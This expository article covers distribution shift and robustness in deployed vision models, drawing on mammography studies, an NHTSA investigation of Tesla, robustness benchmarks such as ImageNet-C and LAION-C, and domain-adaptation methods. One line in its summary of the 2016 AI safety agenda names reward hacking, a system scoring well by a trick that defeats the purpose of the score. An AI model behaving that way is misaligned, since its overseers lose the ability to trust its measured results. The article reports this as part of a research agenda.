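# Robustness to changed conditions in deployed vision systems: driving, medical imaging and satellite imagery

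## Distribution shift and why it counted as an AI safety problem

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why computer vision systems, which classify images or detect objects in them, do worse in a new hospital or in bad weather than in the laboratory. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under such a shift.

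Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, recently ran a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from breast screening in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen in 2022 and 2023. The images came from Siemens, GE and Philips machines at six sites. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 23 or more as alarms because that cut-off worked best across all the images combined. The alarms caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens and GE machines. On the Philips machine they caught 65.7%, and missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found there at screening.

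The software gave Philips images lower scores. Screen-detected cancers had a median score of 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. A separate cut-off of 16 for Philips raised the share of cancers caught to 77.1%, which is still poor. An executive at the software company told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That probably explains much of the gap, though the company has published no details. The Philips figure rests on only 35 cancers, and the software made decisions alone in the study, which no clinic would allow. Still, Philips scores stayed about ten points lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history.

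The problem was not visible in the software's output. The software raised an alarm on 5% of Philips examinations and 23.5% of Siemens ones, so a clinic with only a Philips machine would have seen few false alarms.

### Training, testing and the shared distribution

A developer trains a vision model on labelled images, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels, then tests it on labelled images held back from training. The test score predicts performance in use only if the training images, the test images and the images in use are all independent draws from one probability distribution. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that most supervised learning relies on this "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption, and that real use frequently breaks it.

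Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The standard kinds of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes $p(x)$ but leaves $p(y\mid x)$ the same. For example, a model that learned to find cars in clear weather may have to find them in fog, where the images look different but the definition of a car hasn't changed. The standard remedy is to weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ is the training distribution and $p^*$ is the distribution in use, so that images typical of the new conditions count for more. This works when the two distributions are close. When they are far apart, a few foggy training images carry enormous weights and the estimate becomes too noisy to use. A worse problem is that checking whether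 $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same requires labels from the new conditions, which are usually missing.

**Label shift** changes $p(y)$ and leaves $p(x\mid y)$ alone. Suppose a hospital develops a detector on patients whom doctors have referred, 10% of whom have the disease, and then uses it to screen the general population, where 1% do. Diseased tissue looks the same in both groups. The detector therefore keeps its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that set off an alarm) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases that do not). Let both be 90%. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of alarms that are correct is

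$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Prevalence | True alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | about 8% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | about 4% |

The detector performs exactly as before on sick people and on healthy people, but a doctor who learned in the hospital that half the alarms are real will find that eleven out of twelve are false in screening. The bottom row is close to real breast screening, where radiologists in St. Gallen found about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations. With the cut-off of 23, the software there would have raised roughly 4,200 alarms, 109 of them for actual cancers.

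**Concept shift** changes $p(y\mid x)$, so the same image now has a different correct label. If a professional body narrows its criteria for an abnormal chest X-ray, some films that counted as abnormal last year count as normal this year, but a model trained on last year's labels will still classify them as abnormal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift, meaning shift that develops after release. The new images can look just like the old ones, so detecting the change requires new labels.

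Maharana and colleagues add conditional shift, in which the classes keep their proportions but change in appearance (for example, the "car" class is mostly sedans in training and mostly trucks in use). They also note that work in their own field, adapting models during use, is overwhelmingly about covariate shift.

In practice, it is usually hard to tell which factor caused a shift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at twelve London sites in 2023, using a cut-off the team had chosen on data from 2016. At the two screening services involved, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive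 case above a random negative one) of 0.98 in both the old data and the new. But the old cut-off now flagged too many women, and the team had to change it after about two weeks. Equipment is one possible cause, since a newer Hologic machine had already raised the flagging rate from 6.3% to 10.9% in the older data, but the women who attend may also have changed over the seven years. The error was the opposite of the one in St. Gallen, where there were too few alarms.

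### The 2016 agenda

All of this could pass for quality control. Distribution shift became a problem of AI safety by name in June 2016, when six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley put it on a short list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents: unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. They thought it more productive to start from defects of existing machine learning, and chose five:

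- side effects that the designer never thought to forbid
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the score
- oversight when checking the system's work is expensive
- exploration that does damage
- distributional shift

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh cleaning methods that worked on a factory floor could do harm in an office, and a robot whose training included no pets may try to wash one with soap.

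Distribution shift counted as a safety problem because it can make a system less accurate while its confidence stays high. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its mistakes. If a medical system sends only low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor, a wrong diagnosis with a high score goes unreviewed. The harm can be greater when a system acts by itself. For example, an agent could wrongly infer a power shortage in one region and overload the grid. Developers may also use one learned model as a safety check on another, such as a vision model that has to confirm that a route is clear, and under shift both models can fail without warning.

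Amodei and colleagues require that a model often perform well on the new distribution $p^*$ and detect when it is performing badly, so that it can switch to cautious behaviour or call in a human. The Philips scores in St. Gallen meet neither requirement.

A current US investigation concerns the second requirement. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone and has a function for detecting when their view has degraded. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne material that obscures the view. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns", but it has not ruled that there is a defect.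 Glare is only partly a case of distribution shift, because it removes information from the picture as well as making it unusual. More varied training data cannot restore what the camera never recorded, so detecting the bad conditions matters more.

The 2016 paper also borrows an idea from software engineering, where a component comes with a contract that specifies how it will behave on a given kind of input. Most learned models have only an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which they work if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is rarely met and hard to verify. Amodei and colleagues wanted weaker contracts that people could reason about.

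"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that engineers could handle many present-day problems with ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules. But it predicted that growing autonomy would call for a unified approach, and that work on practical failures would help with both short-term and long-term risks. The case for treating distribution shift as a general safety problem depends heavily on that prediction. Setting a separate cut-off for each mammography machine is a sensible case-by-case fix, but it doesn't help someone designing a cleaning robot.

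### The 2021 agenda and the turn to language models

Later lists of AI safety problems also included robustness. In 2018 Ortega and Maini divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates this scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because its training included no vases. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify) and systemic safety (the wider setting, such as cyberattacks). John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who were part of the 2016 team, also worked on the 2021 paper.

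Hendrycks and colleagues based their case for robustness largely on rare events. A stop sign is a simple visual concept, but it can appear tilted, half hidden, on an LED panel, on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore it. Each variant is uncommon, and a mistake on any of them can be fatal. Training on internet data and petabytes of driving footage had not solved this problem, and they expected future systems to face harder environments than roads. They therefore asked for benchmarks with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, rather than mild ones.

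They also argued that companies have an incentive to make products robust only to the conditions customers meet every day, because preparing for events outside all previous experience brings in no revenue until those events happen. On this view, the market would pay for some robustness, but less than safety requires, so the subject needed its own research community.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the term ML safety only for work that emphasized long-term and long-tail risks, and they focused on problems that greater capability would worsen or that would otherwise grow harder over the decade. They expected robustness to qualify. If larger models reduced the problem on their own, robustness would have a weaker claim to be a safety topic under this definition, however useful it remained.

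In an adversarial attack, somebody alters an input on purpose to make the model fail, whereas natural shift comes from causes such as fog or a new scanner. Amodei and colleagues left attacks to the neighbouring field of security, while Hendrycks and colleagues counted them under robustness but gave them their own subsection.

After 2022 much safety research moved to language models. The 2021 agenda had already discussed models that produce fluent but entirely fabricated explanations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeated the 2016 and 2021 lists as background to the safety of AI assistants. Test-time adaptation, which changes a model's parameters during use using the unlabelled images it is processing, began largely as an answer to distribution shift, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of a much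 broader subject that also includes longer reasoning and tool use.

### What kind of research survived

Work on changed conditions nevertheless continued in driving, medical imaging and satellite imagery. There are three possible answers to what kind of work it now is. More than one can apply to a single paper, so the dispute is over which describes most of the field.

One interpretation is that robustness research survived as reliability engineering, the work of making a given system meet a stated performance level, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a follow-up letter in the Tesla investigation, fits this description closely. It asks for the system's maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* similarly argues that a model has no fixed accuracy of its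 own, because accuracy depends on each hospital's scanners, protocols and patients.

Another answer is that work on distribution shift continued as AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems in general, not just one product. That is true only if the expectation from 2016 was at least partly right. Some methods or findings from cars and scanners would have to carry over to other systems, including much more capable ones, and someone would have to be using them there.

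Robustness may also have survived as benchmark research, with new methods competing on fixed test sets because the test sets exist. Maharana and colleagues report fast growth in continual test-time adaptation since 2022, and they motivate it with self-driving cars and medical imaging. The standard test, however, applies fifteen kinds of corruption to a collection of small photographs, one after another in a fixed order, with 10,000 images for each. Maharana and colleagues concede that such clean boundaries and fixed durations do not capture the irregular changes of real use.

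## How much large pretrained models reduced the problem

To find out whether larger models are less affected by distribution shift, researchers needed a measure of robustness that applied beyond a single product in a single clinic.

### Measuring general robustness

The best-known measure is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich used algorithms to damage the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in fifteen ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes at five severities, so there are 75 damaged versions of the test. They asked researchers to train models on clean photographs and not on the corruptions.

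Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the fifteen corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet gets 100 by definition, and lower is better.

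In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 tests, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, a much weaker network, so it made 55% as many mistakes. On damaged photographs it made roughly 77% as many, based on its mean corruption error of 76.7. They also measured how much each network's error rose between clean and damaged images, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer network did better on damaged images, such as those with fog, mainly because it was more accurate overall.

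Other groups collected new pictures instead of damaging old ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes the main sets. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible, so models should score the same on it, but they score somewhat lower. ImageNet-R contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of the same objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A contains real photographs of objects in scenes so odd that most models of its time misclassified them. Low scores on ImageNet-A therefore result from how the set was built and are little evidence of how often such scenes occur.

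*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that arise in actual use, such as a different camera or hospital, rather than shifts designed to be difficult. It includes wildlife photographs, satellite images and microscope images of tissue.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy under shift, and found that the two rise together, often close to a straight line. Several of these benchmark projects had already noticed this pattern. It held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), for satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, and for a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. It also held across architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and training times.

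If accuracy under shift always rose in line with ordinary accuracy, research on robustness would be largely redundant, because improving one would improve the other. But even a model that follows this trend loses accuracy when conditions change, although the loss is predictable.

Researchers therefore wanted to know whether anything lifts a model above the line. Taori and colleagues had introduced a measure for this in 2020, effective robustness. Let $\beta$ be the line fitted to a set of ordinary models, which gives the expected accuracy under shift for each level of ordinary accuracy. Then for a model $f$

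$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose that models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 60% on sketches. A new model that gets 80% on ImageNet and 70% on sketches has an effective robustness of 10 points. Another model might also get 70% on sketches because it gets 90% on ImageNet, and its effective robustness could be zero. Only the first model's training improved robustness beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

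Miller and colleagues found that scores on ordinary test data and scores under changed conditions were less strongly correlated for some of the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the medical tissue images in WILDS. For the tissue images, choosing the model with the best ordinary test score is therefore a less reliable way to get the best model for changed conditions.

The correlation can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, are enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can use the nuisance features to fit the noise, which does little harm on test images like the training ones but hurts when the nuisance features change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under shift for a linear classifier, and real networks are not linear.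 Still, noisy labels and irrelevant image features are both common in practice.

Another difficulty with effective robustness is that pretraining and the choice of reference distribution both affect the accuracy relations used to measure it, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. The ImageNet test set is the ordinary case for a model trained on ImageNet, but it is just another test set with its own peculiarities for a model trained on web data. The web-trained model's height above the ImageNet line is therefore partly an effect of the chosen baseline.

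### What web images changed

From about 2021, the best vision models were trained on data from the web. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and hundreds of millions of such pairs are available. Li and colleagues note that CLIP did much better than ImageNet-trained models on the older shifted test sets.

Reweighting the training examples, the usual remedy for covariate shift, fails when the new conditions are very different from the training conditions. Training on images from the web covers a much broader range of conditions, including sketches, paintings, blurred snapshots and snowy streets, so many conditions that used to be far from the training data are now well inside the training distribution.

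This explanation also undermines the evidence from the old benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions no longer count as a shift for web-trained models. They searched LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images, for the names of the corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures that resemble the test images. Training on such data unintentionally breaks the 2019 rule against training on the corruptions. Li and colleagues also cite work that found a similar overlap for the test sets based on artistic style. Models could therefore score high on the old benchmarks because they handle unfamiliar images better, or only because they saw similar images in training.

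The distinction may not matter to a carmaker, who wants a system that drives well in fog, even if it does so because it was trained on a lot of fog. But it matters for the prediction in the 2016 agenda, which was about systems in situations nobody had foreseen.

### LAION-C

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues made distortions that should be rare even on the web. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six:

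- *mosaic*, which rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of similar colour
- *vertical lines*, which redraws it as short bent strokes
- *glitched*, which displaces strips of the image and its colour channels
- *luminance checkerboard*, which brightens and darkens alternate squares
- *geometric shapes*, which scatters squares, circles and stars over the picture
- *stickers*, which covers it with patches from other photographs

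Each distortion has five intensities. The images fall into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 students in a dark room, showing each image for 2.5 seconds and allowing 2 seconds to choose a class. Accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities, was as follows.

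| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (best model) | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

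The best model beat the best student by 12 points on average, on distortions it had probably never seen. This is good evidence that large models got better at handling unfamiliar images, not just familiar ones. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models in similar experiments.

At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models recognise what remains of the background. A model that has learned that boats appear on water can do well on this test without seeing the boat. The students and the models also made different mistakes. On a scale where 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures and 0 means no more overlap than chance, their agreement ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45.

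To show that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is, Li and colleagues compared the image features that a CLIP model computes for each dataset. The distance from the web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also pointed out that models score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be hard simply by destroying information. To check for this, they trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so the distorted images keep much usable information.

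The results also suggest that web pretraining does not guarantee robustness. Two mid-sized models score almost the same on ordinary ImageNet, 85.4% and 85.5%, but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The model with the lower LAION-C score was pretrained on LAION's web images. It also divides pictures into coarser patches, which may explain its lower score. Either way, ImageNet accuracy alone would not have revealed the gap of more than ten points.

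### Tests of newer models

Most recent tests concern vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. These models often do well when images are mildly degraded. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, a language model that receives images through a small trained component. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, light and moderate noise left its accuracy unchanged within the margin of error. At the extreme setting, where the noise is as large as the image's full brightness range, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 41.3%.

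This looks like the graceful decline that the 2019 benchmark was meant to encourage, but it may partly reflect that MMMU-Pro also tests knowledge and reasoning from the text of the question. When *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) removed the picture from the same kind of questions, scores fell by only 7 to 17 points, so a worse picture can't lower them much. On MMBench, whose questions depend more on seeing, scores fell by 44 to 51 points.

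Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models from four families on images damaged in 133 ways, varying in type and severity. On MMBench, most mild corruptions lowered scores by a point or less, and even a severe loss of brightness lowered them by only 1.6 points on average. Mild glass blur, which would barely bother a person, lowered them by 8.1 points. Crudely enlarging the image or stretching it elastically could reduce scores by up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity.

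How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide there to how hard it was for a model, which makes it difficult to list the dangerous conditions in advance. Larger models were also not reliably more robust. In the Qwen family, the model with 4 billion parameters lost 26.3 points in its worst case on MMBench, and the one with 30 billion lost 29.4. These models are fairly small by late-2026 standards, so the leading ones may behave better. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) included some stronger commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, in its tests on blurred, rotated, faded and cropped images from chemistry and mathematics questions. It also reports that good accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict robustness.

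*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 images made by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a physical camera, with the lights on or off and at different exposure settings. Digital augmentations only imitate camera effects, and the usual ones did not cover these shifts. Part of the remedy can be to change the camera's settings at capture, which improved accuracy considerably and let a small network compete with much larger ones.

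Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on the same collection and a later one of re-photographed prints. They sorted the real capture conditions by the models' average accuracy and put those averaging below 20% in a separate tier. On the milder conditions, they tested whether synthetic corruptions could predict which pictures a classifier would get wrong after a real camera captured them. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures by how badly it handled synthetic corruptions. The riskiest fifth contained 67% of the failures for pictures on a screen and 45% for prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture. So synthetic corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C are still useful for deciding what to test, even if high scores on them are no longer strong evidence of robustness.

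Most leading models have undisclosed training data, so outsiders can't directly check whether a picture is outside the training distribution. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) started from this problem in *OODBench*, which tests for shift in ordinary photographs with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on common objects that are inconspicuous in the scene or have an unusual form. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on these questions than on typical examples. They chose the difficult cases with the help of models similar to CLIP, so the set leans towards cases that are hard for such models.

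### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest current models still make errors on simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, contains 544 prompts that most people can answer. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, in which three vary the wording, objects or layout of the first (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

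The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and all four variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best model, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

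The 73% needs careful interpretation because a prompt could start a family only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong, so the exam oversamples what those models were bad at. The exam also measures consistency rather than robustness to distribution shift, since a photograph of mugs is an ordinary input. But the variants in a family are in effect very small shifts, and even the leading models don't handle all of them. Some failures that seem to be caused by a new environment may therefore be inconsistency the model already had.

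Other perception tests from 2026 gave such different results that it is hard to say whether models see better or worse than people in general. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 visual tasks, such as counting separate regions, while three people averaged 96.1%. In November, *FlowBench* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about counting or finding objects within a given distance, against 71.3% for people. The people and the models answered different subsets of the FlowBench questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Neither test measures robustness to changed conditions, and the July result may already be out of date.

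### Solved or moved

Scale may have solved the general robustness problem, leaving only problems specific to particular products. The saturated scores on ImageNet-C are consistent with this, but they are just as consistent with the models having seen similar distortions in their web training data. LAION-C is stronger evidence because its distortions were chosen to be rare on the web, and the best models still outperform people on it.

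The competing explanation is that scale moved the problem to conditions that web data lack. The results for upside-down pictures, which people rarely post, and for harsh camera settings are consistent with this. We would also expect trouble wherever the important images are not public, as with mammograms. The St. Gallen detector can't confirm this because its training images came from medical scanners, not the web.

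Crudely enlarged pictures are common on the web, yet they were among the worst cases in *VLM-RobustBench*. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is the architecture and how the models resize and divide images. If that is right, training on more data of the same kind may not help.

On balance, large pretrained models made the problem much smaller and changed where it occurs, but did not solve it. Web-scale training removed most of the performance loss from ordinary noise, blur and changes of style, and some of the loss from distortions it had not covered. The remaining losses are uneven. They depend on the model family and don't track how bad an image looks, so developers have to find them by testing.

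This weakens the 2021 argument that robustness qualifies as a safety problem because it will get harder as models improve. Average accuracy under natural shift has mostly risen as models have improved. The argument holds up better for the other ability Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016, that a model detect when it is performing badly. Most of these benchmarks measure only accuracy, so they would miss a case Wei and colleagues describe, in which a model's confidence drops below the threshold for accepting its answer while its accuracy stays the same.

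## Domain adaptation: preparing a model for new conditions before release

When tests show that a vision model does badly in fog or at night, its developers can try to improve it before release. One way is domain adaptation, which adjusts the model to a target domain (the conditions in which it must work), usually with unlabelled images from those conditions. The labelled images come from a source domain, where labels are easier to get.

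Domain adaptation is often studied on semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement, rider or sky. Labelling the images takes a lot of work because a person has to trace every outline, and fog, darkness and snow hide the outlines. But any car with a camera can collect unlabelled images.

### Datasets and scores

Most studies use the same few datasets. GTA5 has 24,966 frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and its labels come largely from the game's graphics data. Cityscapes has real street photographs taken in clear daytime weather, with 2,975 for training and 500 for validation. ACDC has 4,006 real street photographs, divided evenly among fog, night, rain and snow, with 1,600 for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

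The two standard tasks are adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, which tests whether a model trained on images from a game can handle real streets, and from Cityscapes to ACDC, which tests the change from clear to bad weather. In both, the model trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$, it compares the pixels the model assigned to that class with the pixels that belong to it:

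$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{pixels correctly labelled } c}{\text{pixels that the model labelled } c \text{, or that are } c \text{, or both}}$$

The mIoU is the intersection over union averaged over all classes, 19 in Cityscapes, and expressed as a percentage. Trains appear in few images but count as much as the road, so a model can label nearly all pixels correctly and still score badly.

An mIoU of 75 in snow does not show how much adaptation helped. For that we need two reference points: the score of a model trained only on source data, and the score of the same model trained on target labels. The gap recovered is

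$$G = \frac{s_{\text{adapted}} - s_{\text{source-only}}}{s_{\text{supervised}} - s_{\text{source-only}}}$$

If the source-only model scores 50, the adapted model 65 and the fully supervised model 80, adaptation has closed half of the 30-point gap. All three models should use the same network architecture, because otherwise gains from a better network could be mistaken for gains from adaptation.

Domain generalisation is the harder version of the problem, in which developers have no target images at all and the model must cope with whatever it meets. Domain adaptation only helps with conditions that somebody foresaw and photographed, so of the two, generalisation is closer to the concern of the 2016 safety agenda. (Changing a model after release, while it is in use, is a separate technique.)

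### Aligning features

Early methods tried to make the two domains look the same to the model. Their inspiration was a result by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error $\varepsilon_T$ of a two-class model $h$ on the target domain:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the source domain, $d$ measures how easily models of the same kind can tell the two domains apart, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two domains.

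Feature alignment aims to reduce $d$. Developers train a second network to guess from the main network's internal features whether an image came from the source or the target, and they train the main network to produce features that the second network can't tell apart. If this works, clear and snowy streets produce indistinguishable features, and a classifier trained on one should work on the other.

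Matching the source and target domains as a whole, without target labels, can align the features of snowy pavement with those of clear road. If the target images contain more sky than the source images, a perfect overall match forces some sky features to align with those of another class.

In a comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026, *ICM*), AdaptSegNet, a 2018 method that aligns the network's outputs in this way, scored 33.4 on the ACDC test. They argue that alignment alone is often not enough when appearance changes a lot, which is why most methods now use self-training.

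### Self-training with a slow teacher

In self-training, the model produces its own labels for the target images. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) describes a simple version in which a developer trains a model on the source data, uses it once to label the target images, and trains a new model on both sets. (UDA is unsupervised domain adaptation. A VFM, or vision foundation model, is a large model pretrained on very many images and reused for many tasks.) In the paper's tests on GTA5 and Cityscapes, this raised the score only from 71.8 to 73.6, because the new model also learned the old one's mistakes.

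Modern methods keep improving the labels during training. They use two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, and repeat three steps:

1. The teacher labels an unlabelled target image.
2. The student trains on a labelled source image, and on an altered version of the target image with the teacher's labels. The alteration often consists of pasting in objects from a source image, whose labels are known.
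3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.

The loss that the student minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H\big(f_\theta(x^S),\, y^S\big) + q\,H\big(f_\theta(x^T),\, \hat{y}^T\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the student, $x^S$ and $y^S$ are a source image and its true labels, $x^T$ is a target image and $\hat{y}^T$ the teacher's labels for it. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives a low probability to the label. The weight $q$ is the share of pixels for which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.968. If 60% of the pixels pass, the target image counts 0.6 times as much as a source image. In this scheme the unsure pixels still count, at the same reduced weight as the sure ones.

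The teacher's parameters $\theta'$ follow the student's according to

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.999, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way toward the student. The teacher is therefore roughly an average of the last thousand students, and one bad step hardly affects it. With these refinements and a few others, Englert and colleagues got 79.8, compared with 73.6 for the simple version.

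However, averaging does not remove errors that the student makes consistently. The method also uses the teacher's confidence to estimate the quality of its labels, and distribution shift is known to produce confident mistakes. If the teacher confidently labels foggy sky as road, the student learns that label, and the teacher then becomes more confident in it. *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (Fan, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes this build-up of errors as a central weakness of self-training.

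Masked-image consistency (MIC), from 2023, addresses some of these confusions. It hides square patches of the target image, 70% of them in a common setting, and trains the student to reproduce the labels that the teacher gave to the complete image:

$$\mathcal{L}^M(\theta) = H\big(f_\theta(M \odot x^T),\, \hat{y}^T\big)$$

where $M$ is the mask. The student has to use context to label the hidden parts. Pavement under snow looks like road, but it usually lies between the road and a building, and a model that uses this has a second clue when the texture is misleading.

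### Scores from DAFormer to DINOv3

MIC was the third in a series of methods by Lukas Hoyer and colleagues. DAFormer (2022) introduced a transformer network to self-training and showed the student more source images with rare classes. HRDA (2022) combined high-resolution crops for detail with a larger low-resolution view for context. All three started from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Later methods started instead from a vision foundation model, most often Meta's DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, both trained on very large image collections without labels. The scores below come from *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025), *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), and work by Li, Liu and colleagues. All the methods in the table used unlabelled target images.

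| Method | Pretrained network | GTA5 to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer (2022) | ImageNet | 68.3 | 55.4 |
| HRDA (2022) | ImageNet | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| MIC (2023) | ImageNet | 75.9 | 70.4 |
| VFM-UDA (2024) | DINOv2 Large | 78.4 | – |
| VFM-UDA++ (2025) | DINOv2 Large | 79.8 | – |
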